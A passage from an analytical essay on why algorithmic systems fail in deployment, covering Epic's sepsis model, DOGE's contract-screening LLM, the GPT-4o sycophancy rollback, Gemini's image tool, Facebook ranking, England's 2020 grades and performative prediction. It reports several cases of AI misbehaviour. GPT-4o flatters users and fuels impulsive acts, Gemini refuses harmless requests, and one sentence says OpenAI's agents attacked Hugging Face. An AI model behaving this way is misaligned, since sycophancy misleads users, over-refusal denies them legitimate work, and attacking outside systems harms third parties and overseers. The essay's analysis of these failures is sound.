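*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that first version on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The main measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random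 guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, and raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. About one in eight of the stays with an alert therefore involved sepsis. In most of those, doctors had already given antibiotics in good time. The model picked out only 183 patients with sepsis whose treatment was not timely, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

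Epic disputed the findings. Jercich (2021), in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports the company's argument that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Epic also said that each hospital needed to tune the model, and that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Those patients matter, but the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it to reduce false alarms would mean missing more cases. Changing the threshold would also leave the AUROC at 0.63, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

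The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and he considered them too imprecise to matter to patients. Like the maker of the care-management software, Epic had tested its product against a convenient measure and got a reassuring result. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could appear to predict sepsis when its predictions partly reflected the doctor's suspicion.

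The hospitals' error is clear because any of them could have run the model on its own past patients, as Michigan did. Epic did check the model, using data from 405,000 patient encounters, but a better check was available. Researchers had clinical definitions of sepsis that did not rest on billing codes alone, and the Michigan team used them. The 2021 study did not measure whether the model led to any deaths, and patients without it would have depended on the same busy doctors.

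### Later versions of the sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set each version to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the old one. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop in the next 12 hours.

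Doctors at all four systems saw the new version's alerts, which may have inflated its measured accuracy. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis partly depended on those orders. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this with a silent trial, in which the model scored live patients but nobody treating them saw the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. For the definition on which they had trained the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common response to suspected sepsis. The four-system study found a much smaller drop in a similar comparison. The second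 version is clearly better, but how much earlier than doctors it detects sepsis seems to vary from place to place.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 22 outside studies of several Epic models and found that they generally did worse than Epic had reported. The sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, and the model for predicting missed appointments, the task in the invented clinic, had 0.62. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026), that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair point about the current product, but by Epic's own figures, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

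### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) names several of these mistakes. Engineers routinely draw a boundary around the part of a problem they mean to solve and ignore the rest. This is usually sensible, but fairness and safety depend on people and institutions outside the boundary. The paper calls the resulting mistake an abstraction error and describes five "traps" that lead to it.

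The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which a goal such as fairness has to hold. The care-management software is an example because it relied on patients' bills alone and left out what determined whether they got care. To avoid this trap, Nolan suggests in *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, a summary published by UNICEF, asking whether the predicted outcome is a proxy for the one that matters and what evidence already exists that the predicted outcome is biased. The manufacturer could have answered both questions from published research.

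The portability trap is a failure to see that a solution built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. The second version of the Epic sepsis model caught 60 per cent of cases at Michigan with the alert set at a score of 14, but the matching score at Emory Healthcare in Georgia was 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study, which found that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Those hospitals arguably needed it most. Some places test a model locally before relying on it, as Amsterdam did with one for welfare applications.

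Cases already described also illustrate the other three traps. The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the full meaning of a social idea, such as by treating equally accurate cost forecasts as proof of fairness. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the system around it. Chicago's gunfire alerts, for example, took officers away from other calls. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technical, as the invented clinic did when it bought double-booking software before fixing its telephone line.

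The traps are more useful as a list of places to look for problems than as explanations, because almost any failed deployment will fit at least one of them once the result is known. A team that learns that portability is a risk still needs local data to find out whether its own model will work in a new setting.

### The first 10,000 characters

A 2025 case involving a generative model is a literal example of a partial view. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, wanted to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, wrote a program that gave each contract to a large language model and asked whether it was "munchable", his word for cancelable. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists,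 reports that Lavingia had no experience of health care or government procurement, and that the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

ProPublica (2025) examined the code in *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to "Munch" Contracts*. The program showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about a few pages, so the model could miss a later explanation of why a longer contract was important. Lavingia instructed the model to flag anything not "directly supporting patient care", but did not define core medical services or say what made a consultant necessary. In ProPublica's opening example, the model flagged a contract for internet service, which a hospital system needs.

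Lavingia told ProPublica that he finished the first version on his second day in the job, with AI helping to write the code. He acknowledged that mistakes were made, and said VA staff later corrected the errors caused by cutting contracts short. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said the purpose was to make sure each contract benefited veterans and was a good use of taxpayers' money, and that employees reviewed every decision several times before cancelling or shrinking a contract.

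If those reviews worked, the program mostly wasted the reviewers' time. A flag did not cancel a contract by itself, and an administration determined to cut contracts would probably have cut some without AI. But the VA did cancel hundreds of contracts, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the effects on veterans and the use of the tool, as ProPublica later reported.

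This is the plainest of the four errors, judged by whether a check was available. The limit of 10,000 characters was in the code, so the code's author did not need an experiment to know that the model would miss the rest of a long contract. He could have measured how much that mattered by asking a VA contracting officer to read 50 contracts in full and comparing the answers with the model's. This would have taken perhaps a few days, which is little time given how many contracts were at stake.

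## Immediate interests and basic values that narrow attention

A few days of checking would have exposed the faults in DOGE's contract program, as it would many other errors. Merton's third and fourth causes, immediate interest in one result and basic values that seem to require the action, help explain why capable people skip such checks.

Immediate interests and basic values leave different evidence. An interest usually comes with a target, a deadline and someone measuring progress, and a warning tends to be overridden because it is vague while the target is a number. The evidence for a value is a stated principle and warnings that someone answered by appealing to it. Most organisations have both motives, and it is easy to mistake an interest for a duty.

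Merton conceded that interest does not always blind people. He thought denying that interested people ever calculate was as wrong as assuming that they always do. But they are likely to study the part of the situation that bears on what they want. For example, a company that badly wants people to like its product will spend heavily to find out whether they do.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users excessively. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the plan had potential. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act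 on impulse.

According to its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. The change in personality came from the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals largely determine how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

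OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It initially assessed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose an honest answer about the cereal cafe scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 15 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.45. If it makes up 30 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.8. Two changes that each moved 15 per cent of the weight towards pleasing users would therefore look harmless in separate tests but favour the flattering answer when combined.

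The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual reviews. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and the company was researching related problems. Some of the expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its behaviour, said that it "felt" slightly off.

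OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good metrics. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

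The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. The resulting article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. The version that OpenAI released had stood out in A/B tests partly because it brought people back more often. OpenAI's postmortem says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more worried about tone and style. However, three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports. If it did reach the people who decided on the release, they knew about the concern.

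Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had described the risk of sycophancy in 2021 and that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. Because a check was available, OpenAI's use of users' approval as a measure of answer quality counts as an error. Immediate interest helps explain why the error persisted despite testers' doubts. The product team wanted people to like ChatGPT and return to it, and the approval data bore directly on that goal, while the testers' doubts were not quantified.

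The decision had some justification, because testers probably often feel that a new version is a little odd, and a company that stopped every time would rarely release anything. OpenAI does not say how many earlier updates had drawn similar comments and turned out fine, so it is hard to judge how strong the warning looked at the time, and hindsight makes it look stronger. Still, the company could have spent a day or two finding out what the testers meant.

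Later research suggests that more positive feedback from users would not have revealed the problem. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who had talked to a sycophantic AI about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. A harmful response can therefore get a thumbs-up and be counted as a success, which is one reason A/B tests are a limited safeguard.

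### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The rollback was a compromise. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included that one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back no further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

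In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

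OpenAI soon kept its promise about sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the new main model, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the improvement may partly reflect optimization for the test rather than a broader change in behaviour. Early measurements on real traffic are better evidence, and they showed sycophancy falling by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

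The pressure that had produced the April update continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo linked to the message set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company was pursuing growth and safety at the same time, but employees told the newspaper about a deadline only for growth.

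By 2026, OpenAI's documents for its everyday chat models no longer included sycophancy scores. The safety section of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot but has no separate test for sycophancy. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), which covers ChatGPT's default models, lists no such test in its contents either. OpenAI may still run these tests before release, but outsiders can no longer follow the results from these documents.

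The August release also tested the promise to block launches. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 per cent of messages from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies, three times the 3.3 per cent for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users.

This looks a little like April 2025, when one kind of test also gave a bad sign and live use was reassuring. But the live tests in 2025 had measured whether users liked the model, while in 2026 OpenAI looked for the harmful responses themselves. It also published the bad result, as it had promised to do with known limitations. The simulations are deliberately hard and do not show how often such responses happen in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had promised to block launches over this kind of signal, and it decided that this one was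 not enough to block the launch.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to go through alignment evaluations, which test whether it stays within the limits people set for it, before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI tightened its internal controls in this way after its agents attacked Hugging Face and it realised how capable Astra might be at hacking.

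Sycophancy has outlasted many other faults across the industry. Few customers complain about compliments the way they do about invented references. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, while three, including sycophancy, had grown worse. In October 2026 OpenAI was still working to get ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

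### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a 1991 article by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why a measured goal tends to push out an unmeasured one. In their model, an employee has several tasks that compete for the same time and attention. The employer can measure the results of only some of them, and pays a bonus on those. The employee moves effort to wherever an extra hour pays most. If one task pays a bonus and another pays nothing, the employee neglects the second, however much it matters to the employer.

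Suppose an engineer can spend her hours on getting more people to use a product or on checking it for harm. For each task, her first 20 hours a week are worth $100 each to the company, and any further hours are worth $20 each. On a flat salary, she works 40 hours a week, doesn't mind which task she does, and splits her time evenly as her manager asks. The company gets 40 × $100, or $4,000, of value a week.

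The company then offers her $10 for every hour's worth of progress on user numbers. She works 45 hours, all on user numbers. The company gets 20 × $100 plus 25 × $20, which is $2,500, and pays her a $450 bonus. This leaves it with $2,050, about half of what it had before, and a bigger bonus would not help. Judging by its records, the company would still see a success, because she is working longer and the value of her work on user numbers has risen from $2,000 to $2,500.

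The example depends on the two tasks competing for her time and on her not caring which she does. If she felt strongly about harm, a small bonus might not change what she does, and if checking for harm also helped to attract users, a bonus for one would encourage the other. When the tasks do compete, Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the employer may do best to pay no bonus at all, even on the task it can measure perfectly. Alternatively, it can give the measured work to one person and the unmeasured work to another, who is paid a salary.

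OpenAI had in a way split the job, since its tone team did not need to raise user numbers, and that team did notice the problem. But splitting the job helps little if whoever makes the final decision trusts only the measured evidence. To fix that, OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch.

The theory is about employees and applies to AI training only by analogy, but the analogy is close. An employee may do unmeasured work out of habit or conscience. But in reinforcement learning, reward signals largely determine which answers become more likely, so training does little to preserve a quality that no signal measures.

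### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In 2018 Facebook set out to correct this kind of mistake. Its news feed, the list of posts users see when they open the site, had favoured whatever held people's attention. That January Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the company would instead promote "meaningful social interactions", mostly between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that talking to people we care about is good for us and that passively reading or watching may not be. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Three weeks later Facebook reported that similar earlier changes, mainly showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

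To put the idea into practice, engineers needed something to count, so they assigned points to each type of interaction. Hagey and Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* described the system in 2021, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment or reshare 30. The system then adjusted the points according to how close the people were to each other. Before that adjustment, a photograph with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with four substantial comments would score 120, whether the commenters were congratulating the author or insulting each other.

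According to the documents, Facebook's researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the new ranking had unhealthy effects on political and news content in particular. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed how they campaigned, and one in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Jonah Peretti, who ran the website BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive things his staff produced were now the ones that spread.

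The researchers also proposed remedies, including an end to boosting posts that the software predicted would be reshared in long chains. Facebook made this change for health and civic topics, but according to an internal account of a 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it widely if it would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions. By then the goal and the measure had the same name, so a proposal to reduce the harm could look like a proposal to make Facebook less meaningful.

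Facebook replied that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan hostility in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive there, said that any system of this kind will promote some content that people object to, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. The first point is correct, but the researchers had claimed only that the ranking rewarded angry posts, and Facebook's own experience with the angry emoji supports that claim. Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (*Washington Post*, 2021) that the company gradually cut the emoji's weight from 5 to 0 by September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were as active as before, so at least this part of the harm had brought the company no benefit.

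Experiments on whether the ranking changed what people think had less alarming results. For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they report that these users spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Those people saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised.

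These results do not show that the 2018 change was harmless. Three months is a short time, the participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, and Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of the study. Neither experiment restored the 2017 feed. Because the researchers changed only what some readers saw, they could not have detected an effect on those who post, such as the parties that turned negative.

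Studies of X, formerly Twitter, come closer to supporting the researchers' complaint. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that ranking by engagement showed people more political posts that were angry and hostile than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* the same year that showing people fewer posts full of partisan hostility warmed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, a small effect, though it took only ten days.

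Facebook's case involves more than one of Merton's causes. The company started from a value, and Zuckerberg seems to have held it sincerely, since he was willing to lose some traffic. But comments and reshares had been falling in 2017, which worried the company, so the new measure also served an interest. The choice of measure was an error, and the value made the error harder to correct.

### What researchers and developers say about their own work

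Interviews can show how people think on an ordinary working day, while postmortems cover the few decisions that went publicly wrong. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related fields. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already had a project with such consequences, but none looked for them as a regular part of research. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none.

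Time pressure was a large part of the explanation. A machine learning researcher described wanting to keep going and get results instead of stopping to think about consequences. An associate professor said that people in neighbouring fields could start a project and finish writing a paper within three months. Do and colleagues connect this pressure to publish with Merton's third cause, and Holmström and Milgrom's model would also predict it.

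Some of the answers fit the fourth cause, basic values, better. Several researchers thought that good intentions made harm less likely. A full professor who works on language said that her research was designed to reduce a problem in society, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". She saw no need to worry because she believed in the value of the work, not because she was short of time.

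The study interviewed only twenty academics, most of whom had never released a product, and they were describing their own habits. People who agree to an interview about consequences may also think about them more than their colleagues do, but that probably wouldn't make the results look worse than they should.

Studies of industry find similar pressures with more at stake. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to express their concerns in the metrics those companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem put their own careers at some risk.

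Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. Many already had ethical concerns about their work, from ordinary bugs to its military use. Their employer's incentives, or their own fear of losing a job or a visa, often limited what they could do. These engineers could see the harm, so their attention had not narrowed, but they could do little about it. Training them to foresee more would therefore achieve little by itself.

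### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added a tool for making pictures of people to its chatbot, Gemini, and switched the tool off three weeks later. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, according to press reports, and others had found that Gemini refused to draw white people.

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that Google tuned Gemini to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, which had made violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. Google also wanted Gemini to show a range of people, because it has users all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range of people made no sense, such as those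 about a particular historical setting. The model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused harmless requests.

Raghavan presents the range of people in the pictures mostly as a way to make the product work for everyone, and says that Google never wanted inaccurate historical pictures. A commercial interest would lead to the same tuning. His account gives little support to the many critics who saw this as a clear case of basic values, in which Google's staff cared so much about diversity that accuracy stopped mattering to them.

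Error explains most of what happened. A tester could have found the fault in an afternoon by typing in a few historical requests. Showing that values were the cause would require evidence that someone raised the problem and was told it did not matter, or kept quiet for fear of seeming to object to diversity. Google's explanation contains no evidence either way. Values may still have affected which tests people thought of, because a team correcting a known wrong will naturally check whether the correction worked but may be slower to check whether it went too far. Google began letting paying users make pictures of people again in August 2024, six months after the pause.

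### England's exam grades in 2020

England's attempt to grade school leavers without exams offers much better evidence that basic values narrow attention. The government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of Covid-19. To be fair to other year groups, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to maintain standards as far as possible and keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. If grades rose sharply in 2020, they would be worth less, and students from 2019 or 2021 competing for the same places and jobs would lose out.

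Ofqual asked teachers for the grade they thought each student would have got and a ranking of the students in each subject. It expected teachers to be generous, which they were, so it used a statistical formula for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. The formula took the grades a school had achieved in a subject over the past three years and adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. Students then received the resulting grades in the order their teachers had ranked them. Large classes got no benefit from the teachers' proposed grades.

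If nobody at a school has got the top grade in chemistry for three years, and this year's class of 20 has ordinary earlier results overall, the formula can't give the best student that grade, however brilliant she is. If somebody failed in most of those years, the student ranked last may fail too, without having sat an exam. Three years of results are weak evidence when classes are very small, so Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades for those classes instead. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of the top two grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, more than twice as much as at state comprehensives.

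Students got their results on 13 August. Ofqual had lowered 39.1 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed and raised 2.2 per cent. Most reductions were by a single grade, but that was enough for some students to lose a university place. After protests and threats of legal action, the government withdrew the formula on 17 August and gave students their teachers' grades unless the formula had given them a higher one.

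Many people had warned about Ofqual's grading model. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts in April, but they would not sign the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. In July the House of Commons Education Committee warned that the model might disadvantage particular groups of students and asked Ofqual to publish it. Jon Coles, a former senior official at the education department, told Williamson the same month that the grades would be at best 75 per cent accurate. Scotland had withdrawn a similar scheme two days before the English results came out.

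Ofqual had tested its formula on the 2019 results and knew that many individual grades would be wrong. It expected appeals to deal with the worst of them. Ignorance and error about what the formula would do therefore explain little here. The officials had weighed inaccurate grades for some students against higher grades for everyone, which they thought they had a duty to prevent. In de Zwart's terms, much of the harm was a permitted outcome. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told Members of Parliament in September that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing. He said the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the formula. That mistake was about how people would react rather than about the grades.

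Immediate interest played some part, because the government needed results by August that universities would trust. But it could have had those by accepting the teachers' grades, as it finally did. It rejected that option for five months on the respectable principle that standards must not slip. The result resembles Merton's example of the Protestants whose austerity made them rich. The share of A-levels awarded one of the top two grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent, and Ofqual did not bring it back to roughly its earlier level until 2023.

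## Predictions that change what they predict

Ofqual could test its formula on the 2019 exam results because students had earned them before the formula existed. A test like this is harder to interpret once people have acted on a prediction, since their actions may have changed the outcome. This effect is Merton's fifth cause, which applies to forecasts about people but not about comets. In 1936 he borrowed the logician John Venn's phrase "suicidal prophecies" for predictions that defeat themselves.

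Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case. In his invented example, the Last National Bank is sound on a Wednesday morning in 1932, but a false rumour spreads that it cannot repay its depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so when enough people believe the rumour and queue for their money, the bank fails, and the rumour becomes true within two days.

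Such a prediction is hard to correct because whoever made it can point to the outcome as proof. Merton called this a "reign of error". His main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, and many of those workers, shut out of other jobs, then had little choice but to work for employers facing strikes. As evidence that exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had started to admit Black workers.

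Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy begins with a false belief. But even when a model trained on good records describes the past accurately, its users can bring about or preserve the outcome it predicts.

### Retraining on results the model has influenced

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can account for this reaction and still come true. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), they did not show how to find such a forecast efficiently.

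Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary training assumes a fixed data distribution, in which each kind of case and outcome keeps the same frequency whatever the model predicts. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model. D(θ) is the distribution that results when people use a model whose internal numbers are θ. The loss measures the model's error on one case.

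A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the first model produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average loss of θ on D(θ_stable).

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A model is *optimal* if its average loss on its own data is at least as low as every other model's average loss on that other model's data:

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises the average loss of θ on D(θ).

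A bank's forecast of defaults can increase defaults if the bank uses it to set interest rates. Suppose a bank's borrowers are all alike, and 4 per cent of them default at its lowest rate. The bank raises the rate in line with its forecast, and higher rates push more people into default, so the default rate is 4 per cent plus half the forecast. A forecast of 4 per cent therefore leads to a default rate of 6 per cent. The bank retrains its model and forecasts 6 per cent, but 7 per cent default. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 8 per cent, which matches the resulting default rate.

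This stable forecast is exactly right, but the bank has doubled its defaults. The forecast also does not minimise the loss. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and the loss is the square of the gap between forecast and result, the 8 per cent forecast has an average loss of 0.0736. If the bank instead forecast that nobody would default, it would charge the lowest rate, 4 per cent of borrowers would default, and the average loss would be 0.04. A bank that keeps retraining on its latest results would never discover the forecast with the lower loss.

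Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. The convexity constant, γ, is the least curvature of the loss, pictured as a bowl with the best model at the bottom. A more sharply curved bowl holds the best model more firmly in place when the data shift. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

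ε < γ / β.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the loan example, ε is 0.5, and the distance from 8 per cent halves each round.

Suppose a clinic makes more reminder calls when it forecasts more missed appointments. The share of appointments missed is 44 per cent minus 1.2 times the forecast, with a minimum of zero. A forecast of 20 per cent would be exactly right, but because ε is 1.2, a clinic that starts at 25 per cent moves further from 20 each time it retrains. The last column of this table shows the same clinic if it trains each new model on the two most recent rounds of data instead of only the latest.

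| Model version | Loan defaults forecast (%) | Missed appointments forecast, latest round only (%) | Missed appointments forecast, last two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 27.2 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 30.4 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 19.4 |
| Eventually | 8 | alternates between 0 and 44 | 20 |

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that including data from earlier rounds when retraining leads to a stable model for a broader class of problems. However, a stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which methods that look for a stable model converge to the model with the highest loss of all.

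Perdomo has since shown that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if people's reactions are abrupt. Calibrated forecasts match the outcomes on average, so about 30 per cent of cases with a 30 per cent forecast turn out positive. But calibrated forecasts can be useless. For example, an event might happen whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and never otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 49.9 and 50 per cent will be almost exactly right on average, since the event will happen about half the time, but nobody will learn anything from the forecasts.

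Most of this work is still mathematical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews 84 works on the subject and reports that researchers have tested many of the proposed remedies only in theory or on synthetic data. It also proposes a way for organisations to rate how strongly a prediction affects its own outcome and how serious the result would be.

### Patrols that follow police records

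Predictive policing is the best-known example of a self-fulfilling loop. Police find some crimes only because they are there to see them. If software sends officers where past records show the most crime, the officers add to those records, and the software sends them back.

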